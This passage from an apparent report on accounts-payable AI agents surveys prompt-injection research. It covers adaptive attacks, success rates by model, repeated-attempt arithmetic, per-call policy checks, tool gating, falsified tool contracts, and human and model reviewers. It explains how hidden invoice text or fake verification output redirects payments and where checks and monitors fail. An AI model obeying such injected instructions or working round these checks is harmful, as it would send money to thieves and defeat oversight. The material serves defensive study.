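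Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) had found similar differences between models in a simulated market, where customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors, dealt with sellers' agents and paid them. Some sellers tried to manipulate the customers' agents with methods ranging from fake credentials to prompt injection. Under prompt injection, agents running GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative seller. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

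### Attackers who adjust to the defence

An attacker who fails with one message can try another, and an adaptive attack is designed and revised in this way against the particular defence being tested. It usually does better than an attack from a published list. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that its researchers make their attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. In one of their methods, a second model proposes injections and the system under attack returns a probability score for each, which the second model uses to improve its next proposal.

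Another method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, needs no knowledge of how the target works. It generates candidate injections, tries them on the target, discards the ineffective ones and refines the promising ones until one succeeds. SecurityWeek reported that, in an email scenario, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Between the two versions, Google DeepMind (2025) had fine-tuned the model on a large set of realistic injections so that it would ignore them and carry on with the user's request. The training helped, but an attack that works about half the time would still be very useful to an attacker.

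Adapting doesn't always pay. It raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 cases out of 24, according to SecurityWeek.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ran a broader test, on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Using automated search and human attackers, they beat all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time. A low rate in a defence's own paper therefore deserves little weight until someone has tried hard to break the defence.

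Those 12 defences used prompts or training to make the model resist attacks, or filters to detect them. None of them limits the agent's calls by fixed rules, so the result doesn't affect the proofs about per-call checks. But it does mean that relying on a filter to catch a doctored invoice is risky. The attackers also had advantages that a thief might lack, including many tries and quick feedback. A thief who emails an invoice to a company may hear nothing for a month, but he can rent the same model, build a similar agent and practise on that.

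Even large collections of successful attacks favour robust models. In the public competition, people found far fewer successful attacks against the more robust models, so the resulting benchmark tests those models mostly with attacks developed against more susceptible ones.

### Rates for the newest models

*FrontierBreach* covers several of the strongest models of late 2026. PromptArmor takes long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks based on ones its staff have found in the real world. The attacker's aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems. The attacks succeeded as follows:

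| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The average over the first 21 models was 34.9%. Some of the margins overlap, so the order of the top models is uncertain. PromptArmor reports "k=5" runs, which apparently means five per test case. The attacks seem to have been prepared in advance rather than revised against each model. If so, a patient attacker could probably do better.

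OpenAI's own figures are in the same range. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. According to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so 2.87% succeeded. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. An accounts-payable agent mainly faces indirect attacks, because strangers write the invoices and the company's staff write the instructions.

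Anthropic has published success rates by number of attempts, which are the most useful figures for judging the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Its tests use an adaptive attack tool called Shade. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. Those last two percentages would fit a test of only 14 scenarios, with attacks succeeding in 11 and 8 of them, so they may be rough.

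Safeguards around the model can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, VentureBeat reported from the model's system card, the developer's account of its tests. With safeguards on and extended thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments. VentureBeat also reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew about, and only on connectors, which link the model to outside services. A high robustness score on that test is therefore weaker evidence than a similar score against an attacker who adapts.

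The choice of test matters as much as the choice of model. Single attempts to trick Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its results. VentureBeat reports a rate of 5.9%, 59 times as high, for the same model in the browser test without safeguards. A company can't assume either rate applies to its own agent reading its own invoices. To find that rate, it would have to run a test with messages similar to its real mail.

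### What repetition does to a low rate

An email costs a thief almost nothing, so the rate for one attempt is less important than the chance that at least one of many succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each email independently has a 1% chance of tricking the model, a thief who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The chance reaches 50% after 69 emails.

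| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt is one-tenth as likely to trick the model, a thief has to send roughly ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. That is progress if somebody notices the emails, but otherwise it does little to stop the thief.

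Attempts are often not independent, though, and the formula can then be far off. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after 8 tries and near certainty long before 200. The measured rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others almost impossible, so repeated tries at the hard ones added almost nothing.

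Trying many different attack texts can succeed far more often than repeating one. Suppose 1% of a thief's texts always work on a given agent and the rest never do. If the thief picks one text at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of success is 1%. With 100 different texts chosen at random, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. *Beyond Instruction Override* ran its agents at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so sending the same text again would add very little.

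Aljumaily and colleagues tested how often a very small open model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could be tricked into using a tool. They counted an attack as successful if the model issued the planted call with the attacker's value in it. The best kind of attack worked about half the time, and they calculated a 99.8% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Adding a warning to the model's prompt lowered that chance only to 99.5%. If the attacker sent the same prompt each time, the chance after ten attempts fell to 93.6%, with an uncertainty range from 82.2% to 98.9%.

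Dependence can also help the thief, who can learn from each failure. Later attempts then succeed more often than the first, and the formula gives too low a figure. Conversely, a company that spots one hostile invoice can block the sender and warn its staff, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. When many companies run the same agent on the same model, a text that works on one of them will probably work on others. A hundred companies that each face a 1% risk could then go a year without losses before many of them lose money in the same week.

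### Whether better models will end the problem

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). It planned to keep reducing the risk by training an AI attacker to find new injections in simulation and responding quickly to those it found. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre came to a similar conclusion that month. The security expert Bruce Schneier had been blunter in August 2025, writing, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

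Since then the rates have dropped. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attempts succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the single-attempt rate was about 18% for Opus 4.6 and 0.1% for Mythos Preview, and the rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any model can be tricked with enough attempts. OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model's training leads it to refuse.

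These findings don't refute David C's argument about guarantees, because training only makes a model less likely to obey an attacker. No number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail. For example, if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only if the attempts resemble what the next attacker sends.

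For a company deciding whether to let an agent pay bills, the disagreement depends partly on what it compares the agent with, since its clerks can also be tricked. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker or threaten them, so the employer limits the refunds. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective. If the standard is how well a person resists, a model could become good enough even if it can still sometimes be tricked.

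The comparison with a clerk is reasonable but leaves out an advantage for the thief. He can try thousands of messages on the same model before sending the best one to the company, but he has no copy of the clerk to practice on. A flaw in a popular model also affects everyone who uses it, while a clerk who falls for a trick affects one employer. So an agent with the same average error rate as a clerk could still be riskier. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, made a related objection to OpenAI's plan. He told Nolan that hunting for attacks catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic".

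OpenAI also acknowledges that the most effective attacks now resemble ordinary social engineering. One that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked 50% of the time in tests with a particular user request. OpenAI says filters that classify incoming text usually miss these attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Its answer, which David C also recommends, is to design the system so that a successful attack can do only limited damage.

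A model that never obeyed a planted instruction could still pay a forged invoice. *SEAM* tests a comparable situation, in which the pages the agent reads are all harmless and truthful but the facts on them conflict. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another notes that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

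Zhou and colleagues found that general-purpose open-weight and flagship agents made bookings like this in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. The agents had nearly always opened the page containing the decisive fact, and those that reasoned at length often wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. The five proprietary configurations, which included Claude Opus 5.5, made such bookings in at most 3.6% of runs, although for three of them this was partly because they left much of the harmless work unfinished.

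An accounts-payable agent faces the same kind of conflict when the supplier file and the invoice list different accounts, and a cautious agent would stop and ask.

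## Experiments with fixed rules applied to each call

Even a good model sometimes makes a harmful call, so it matters a lot how the surrounding software handles calls. By default, the three kits that Mellafe Zuvic audited in June 2026 run a call without checking its values against a policy.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model gave, usually check the format of the values, and run the tool. LlamaIndex checks that a tool with that name exists, then passes on the model's values. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions and an access key that the company can restrict. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied. LangChain also lets developers attach callbacks, functions that run alongside a tool call, but a check placed in one may not stop the call, because the callback's return value doesn't reliably do so.

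To show that the gap is real, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output containing a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system, and a similar demonstration on LlamaIndex had the same result. ScopeGate, which checks each call before it reaches the tool, blocked the identical request. The finding about Stripe's toolkit comes only from reading its code. Mellafe Zuvic treats all three cases as documented design choices that leave the checks to developers, and doesn't report them as vulnerabilities.

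### Two payments through ScopeGate

ScopeGate is ordinary software that applies a policy the company has written beforehand. Suppose the policy is the earlier one, with 200 verified suppliers and a limit of $20,000 per payment. One of those suppliers, a stationer with account K, sends an invoice for $1,800. The agent should call pay(K, 1800), but hidden text in the invoice might trick it into calling pay(T, 1800), where T is a thief's account. ScopeGate would handle the two calls as follows:

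1. It checks that the policy lists the tool. Both calls use the payment tool, so both continue. A call to an unlisted or misspelled tool would stop here.
2. It checks every restricted value against its allowlist. K is on the list of supplier accounts. T is not, so ScopeGate refuses pay(T, 1800) and the payment tool never runs.
3. It checks that the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. The stationer's $1,800 passes.
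4. It checks for an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The key has to come from trusted software and not from the model. If the runtime has supplied one for this invoice, the call passes.
5. It allows the call, because the call has passed every step. In any other case, including an error inside ScopeGate itself, the answer is a refusal.

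The rules allow the payment to the stationer and block the one to the thief. The caterer's invoice, genuine or not, would also fail at step 2, because account N isn't on the list.

Step 4 of ScopeGate's published algorithm only checks that a key is present. If the runtime issued a new key for every call, instead of one for every invoice, a tricked agent could pay the stationer ten times. The ceiling also applies to each call separately. A monthly limit, such as 10 payments to new accounts, needs a counter of earlier calls, which the algorithm doesn't have.

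### How the checks held up

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared ways around ScopeGate. They included changing the capitalisation of an account name, adding invisible characters, substituting letters that look alike, supplying odd amounts and leaving out the idempotency key. ScopeGate allowed none of them.

In an adaptive test that followed, the model GLM-5.2 had 40 tries at getting an unauthorised call through and was told the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorised calls. Nine other tries were malformed, and two were legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test of legitimate work, ScopeGate refused none of the 10 calls made by two models.

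The prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate. Computers use a special value, "not a number", for the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Testing whether this value is greater than another always returns false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than $20,000 lets it through. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be finite and within the range, and "not a number" fails that test. The mistake is easy to make, and it breaks the guarantee a per-call check is supposed to give, which assumes that the software enforces the policy its developers intended.

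These tests are small and use simulated payments. Even with no refusals in ten legitimate calls, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence), and a company with 490 routine payments a month would notice a rate of even 1%. The small number of attacks matters less than it would in a test of a model, because software that refuses account T once will refuse it every time under the same policy. The main danger is therefore a kind of input that nobody tried.

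A much larger test supports the same conclusion. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks against 14 models, with and without a check developed by Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies. The attacks came from a public competition in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into breaking its policy, for prizes totalling $6,500.

Three of the competition's levels permitted some payees and forbade all others. On those levels, the agent without the check paid a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, it did so in none of 69,297. Many runs reused attacks by the same person, so they were not independent. Uchibeke therefore counts each of the 790 attack sessions once and puts the upper limit on the true rate of forbidden payments with the check at 0.38% per session.

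Most of the resistance came from the models themselves, and five of the 14 never paid a forbidden payee on these levels. Nearly half of the 140 payments to forbidden payees came from a single session. At least 111 of the 140 came from one type of trick, a message that imitated the output of a payee-verification tool and convinced the model that somebody had already approved the payee. The trick worked on seven models, but it could not work on the check, which compares the payee with the list and does not use the conversation. An accounts-payable agent could face the same trick in an invoice stating that the finance department has already confirmed the new bank details.

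An important difference from invoice processing is that the competition's attackers talked to the agent directly instead of hiding instructions in documents. The competition also had no legitimate customers, so its results don't measure how much honest work the check would block. The check allowed payments in 25,370 of the runs, so its zero didn't come from refusing everything. But all of those runs began with an attack, and Uchibeke warns that a permitted payee doesn't prove that a payment was legitimate.

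### Hiding the payment tool until it is needed

A check like ScopeGate runs when the model makes a call. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) propose risk-aware causal gating, which acts earlier by hiding dangerous tools until the task requires them and somebody has authorised their use. It extends OWASP's advice to leave out unneeded functions by letting the set of tools change at every step of a task.

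The method gives each tool a contract, a software-readable description of what the tool needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. At every step, planning software looks for the lowest-scoring series of tools that leads from the current state to the user's goal, with a penalty added to the score for risky tools, and shows the agent only the next tool in that series. If that tool is risky and its authorisation is missing, the software instead shows a tool that can obtain the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm a payment. If there is no such tool, the software doesn't show the agent any risky tools.

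Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools and a scripted agent that obeyed every injected instruction to call a tool it could see. The table shows how often the agent called the attacker's chosen tool.

| Tools shown to the agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All of them | 100% |
| Those that could run at that moment | 75% |
| Only the next one the task needed | 25% |
| Only the next one, and only if authorised | 0% |

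Replacing the script with seven real models gave the same results in the last two rows. Under the full method, the agent also completed all of its legitimate tasks, and the real models used about 17% more tokens than with the version that ignored authorisation. When the penalty was too small, the planner kept choosing dangerous shortcuts that the gate then refused, and half the tasks that required authorisation failed. The 25% in the table depends on the benchmark's design, which includes a dangerous shortcut in a quarter of the tasks.

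Hiding tools helps least at the moment of payment, because the payment tool has to be visible then. Iyer and Suresh Babu say their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation, or false values in a call to it. An agent that read a hidden instruction in an invoice still has that instruction in its context when the payment tool appears, and can then call the tool with the thief's account number. The method would be more useful for a general office assistant that pays a bill once a month than for an agent whose tasks nearly all end in a payment.

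The authorisation must also come from a source the attacker can't influence. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let injected text set the authorisation, the attack success rate went back up to 25%. A tool that reads invoices should therefore never be able to mark a payment as confirmed.

### When the tool's own description is false

Causal gating relies on accurate contracts, but a company may get some of its tools, with their contracts, from outside suppliers. In a follow-up paper, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) attacked the contracts rather than the agent. They falsified a dangerous tool's contract so that the tool appeared able to run immediately and complete the user's task in one step. The planner then chose the tool as the most efficient route and showed it to the agent. This worked for all eight dangerous tools they tried. Relabelling a tool as low-risk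 was much less effective, because the planner only considers tools that are useful for the task.

Their defence, ContractGuard, adds three checks. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature, compares the important fields with a trusted reference copy, and compares what a tool reports after running with what its contract says it produces. The researchers tested it against 256 combinations of alterations for each tool. With each weaker version, some alteration succeeded on seven of the eight tools, but none succeeded when all three checks were used. The tests also showed that an earlier version of ContractGuard missed an attacker who kept a trusted signature but deleted the authorisation requirement.

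The eighth tool transfers money. Its test task included a legitimate route to authorisation, so the agent could reach the tool without an attack, and the researchers didn't count reaching it as a success for the attacker. An accounts-payable agent likewise has a legitimate route to its payment tool every time it pays a bill.

ContractGuard blocked no honest tools in the simulation, but an attacker who can replace its reference copy can disable the defence. The third check runs only after the tool has acted. It can stop a false result from unlocking further tools, but Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that it can't recall money already sent. For payments, they recommend adding a control that runs before the payment, such as a trial run or a person's confirmation.

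### Rules written for one task at a time

A company-wide policy has to permit everything any legitimate task might need. Rules for a single task can be much tighter, but writing them by hand for every request is laborious, so Progent, ToolFence and VIGIL use a language model to write them.

In Progent, the model reads the user's request before the agent has seen any untrusted text, and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which values. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules, which hostile text may influence. Progent therefore checks each proposal with a solver, a program that reasons exactly about logical conditions, to see whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

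*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested rules that GPT-4o wrote and updated for an agent also running on GPT-4o. The rules reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, or to 2.5% without the updates. The researchers approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. A careful user might lower the rate further and would have few requests to review, since only 6% of the updates needed approval.

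An accounts-payable clerk might ask the agent to "pay this month's invoices" without giving any account numbers. The company could list its 200 verified accounts in a permanent set of rules, which Progent supports. The 490 routine payments would then need no approval, but each of the 10 new accounts would need approval because adding it would widen the agent's permissions.

ToolFence also has a model turn the user's request into permissions before the agent reads anything else. Each permission is for one tool and limits where its sensitive values may come from, the stage of the task at which it can be used and the number of uses. Ordinary software checks every call against these permissions. If they leave out a legitimate step, a separate model can add a permission for it. That model sees the user's request and the type of call, but not the call's actual values.

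Controls on values matter a great deal in banking. Li and colleagues went through AgentDojo's 144 combinations of banking task and attack, and found that 42 of them are within-tool hijackings, which use only tools that the user's task also needs. They then tested the permissions on a set of proposed banking calls, adding one kind of restriction at a time:

| Restrictions in force | Unauthorised calls accepted |
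|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.3% |
| Tool and source of values | 84.5% |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 45.2% |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 6.0% |

ToolFence accepted all the legitimate calls at every level. The researchers had added many repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage to the set, which partly explains the large drops in the last two rows. Even so, the limit on uses in the last row is relevant to invoices because it stops an agent from paying the same bill twice.

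In VIGIL, a language model also does the checking, so it is not really a fixed-rule system. It derives constraints from the user's request, has the agent work out possible actions without carrying them out, and then checks whether each action meets the constraints and is necessary for the task. It mainly defends against hostile tool descriptions and fake error messages, such as one with an instruction to recover by using a "backup" tool. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *VIGIL* that the success rate of these attacks fell from 73.8% to 8.1% with the model Qwen3-max and from 58.9% to 12.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they removed the checking step, the rate with Qwen3-max rose to 45.1%.

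One sample constraint for a travel booking permits payments to merchants and forbids payments to private individuals, so it would allow a payment to a thief with a business account.

In these tests, and in the mostly simulated comparison by Aljumaily and colleagues, tighter rules stopped more attacks. But most of the attacks came from published collections, and nobody adapted them to the defence being tested. This matters most for the parts that rely on a model (the rule-writers, ToolFence's reviewer and VIGIL's checker), because an attacker may be able to influence the model's judgment.

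ToolFence's worst results point to this weakness. They came on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread their instructions over several emails, files and calendar entries so that the harmful step looks like ordinary work. These attacks succeeded 20.1%, 29.4% and 38.3% of the time on the three models tested with ToolFence. Li and colleagues explain that the reviewer sometimes granted permissions that were too broad, which the software then enforced correctly.

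### Blocked work and delay

Strict rules also block some legitimate tasks. CaMeL's designers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Researchers working on rival defences have measured much larger losses. Li and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo using Qwen3-max, and timed them on a subset of 200 cases. They counted an attack as successful if the simulated environment showed that the attacker's goal had been achieved.

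| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 6.3 seconds |
| A model that removes suspicious text | 63.2% | 0.8% | 9.5 seconds |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 10.3 seconds |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 81.7 seconds |

Lin and colleagues found a similar loss in their harder version of AgentDojo, which has 496 tools and random failures. Qwen3-max completed 46.8% of tasks with CaMeL and 79.6% without a defence. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference from the designers' figures, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing the data. The rival groups also had some interest in CaMeL doing badly, though the two groups got similar results separately.

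The delay is fairly unimportant for invoices because CaMeL could process them overnight. At 82 seconds each, 500 invoices a month would take it about 11 hours. Blocked work matters more because a person has to do it. If the losses in the table carried over to invoices, staff would handle about 10 more invoices a month by hand with ToolFence and 116 more with CaMeL. The actual numbers could be quite different, especially for CaMeL, whose policy checks block more banking tasks than other kinds of tasks.

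VIGIL's effect on ordinary tasks depends heavily on the model. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 79.6% to 74.5% with Qwen3-max, but from 65.3% to 40.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lin and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a cautious checker, and acknowledge that exploring many possible actions can take a lot of computing. Shi and colleagues report that Progent kept agents about as useful as before, so its main drawback is likely to be the approvals. Simple checks on a finished call are much faster. Uchibeke cites an earlier measurement of 53 milliseconds for the check in the bank competition.

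The table also shows why a company shouldn't choose a defence by its AgentDojo score. The model that filters out suspicious text did almost as well as ToolFence on AgentDojo. But on AgentLAB's long attacks, with the same underlying model, attackers succeeded 60.3% of the time against that filter and 29.4% of the time against ToolFence.

### False entries and new payees

None of these experiments tested an allowlist that included a thief's account. Even a perfect check would allow payments to the thief in that case. The bank competition came closest, with a level whose policy permitted any payee. The check there allowed 1,912 of the 1,928 transfers that the models requested and refused the other 16 because of their amounts. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that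 people make mistakes when they write them.

Five unauthorised calls got past ToolFence's full set of restrictions, all from one AgentDojo task in which the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The permission required the number to come from a trusted source, and the user counts as one. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limit of checking where values come from. The same thing would happen if a clerk believed a fake email about a supplier's new bank details and typed the number into a request to the agent.

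New payees are also a problem for defences that look for signs of manipulation. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so retrieved text determines where the money goes even though the payment is legitimate. Some defences try to detect an injection by testing whether retrieved text caused the call. According to *APEX*, an audit by Ahad and colleagues found that a legitimate lookup of this kind looked more like an attack, on average, than a payment to somebody the user never named. Such a defence could therefore flag the caterer's genuine invoice and miss a theft.

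This difficulty doesn't arise in the benchmarks because their designers decide in advance which account belongs to the attacker. In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the account number on the bill counts as correct. A realistic test of new payees would use pairs of invoices, one genuine and one forged, that differ only in the account number. Fixed rules can't tell the two apart, so the test would measure how well the person or system that confirms new accounts distinguishes them.

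## Experiments with human and model reviewers

The reviewer at an approval gate can be a person or a second model. Researchers have mostly tested reviewers on coding commands and simulated errands, not on invoices. They measured how often each kind of reviewer lets a harmful action through, and how much this depends on what the reviewer sees.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well this works. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded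 whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

The drop is a clear case of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have approved so many harmless requests. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low rate, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six. Perhaps they didn't read the command, didn't understand it, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. The study can't separate these explanations.

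Claude Code's real users approve 97% of its permission prompts. On its own, this is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. The 39% isn't a measure of vigilance, because some users may want a different design.

Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are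 also among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. A prompt that reads "Pay the caterer's invoice?" has the same fault if it leaves out the account number.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and a comparison like this depends heavily on which commands the testers see. Its reviewer is designed to stop clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the harm.

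### How the automatic reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens when the agent wants to act:

1. Software allows some actions without review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder.
2. For most other actions, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word answer on whether to block. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
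3. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If the agent is running without a person present, it stops.

The reviewer doesn't see the agent's messages or its tool results. Anthropic removes the messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, such as by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. It removes the tool results because they can contain hostile text. If a planted instruction leads the agent to post the company's passwords to an outside website, the reviewer never reads the instruction, but it can still see that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be posted. A separate scanner checks incoming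 text and warns the agent when something looks like an injection.

The reviewer can't tell where a value came from, and this drawback matters a lot for payments. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay this month's invoices, and the agent calls pay(N, 4200). The reviewer sees the request and the call, but not whether N came from the supplier file, an invoice or a planted instruction. Showing it the invoice would expose it to any text a thief had put in it, and still wouldn't reveal a good forgery. A safer option is to have ordinary software check whether N is in the supplier file and pass the result to the reviewer, although a fixed rule could then make much of the decision without a model.

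Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data outside missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30% (at 95% confidence). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The instruction "Pay this month's invoices" is just as vague,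 because it leaves unclear which accounts the clerk means.

A payment agent might do better with the first check alone. If these rates carried over, the agent would hold about 43 of the company's 500 payments a month instead of 2, and would miss fewer than half as many harmful ones. Most suppliers can wait a day for their money, whereas a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls in a session can't stop that often.

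Two outside companies also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of these attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the gain was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from patching the ones Apollo had shared.

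Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each ten times, in which success would have meant harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. The results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, better show what a reviewer can add. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time under its automatic review, which OpenAI has since updated. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so neither auto mode nor Codex's automatic review faced an attacker who was adapting to it.

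*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and a model reviewer they could do little to inspect or adjust. A finance department that relied on such a reviewer could have trouble explaining to auditors why a particular payment went through.

### What the approval screen shows

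People may approve harmful actions partly because the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles suppliers' invoices and whose user has told it to give the outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse.

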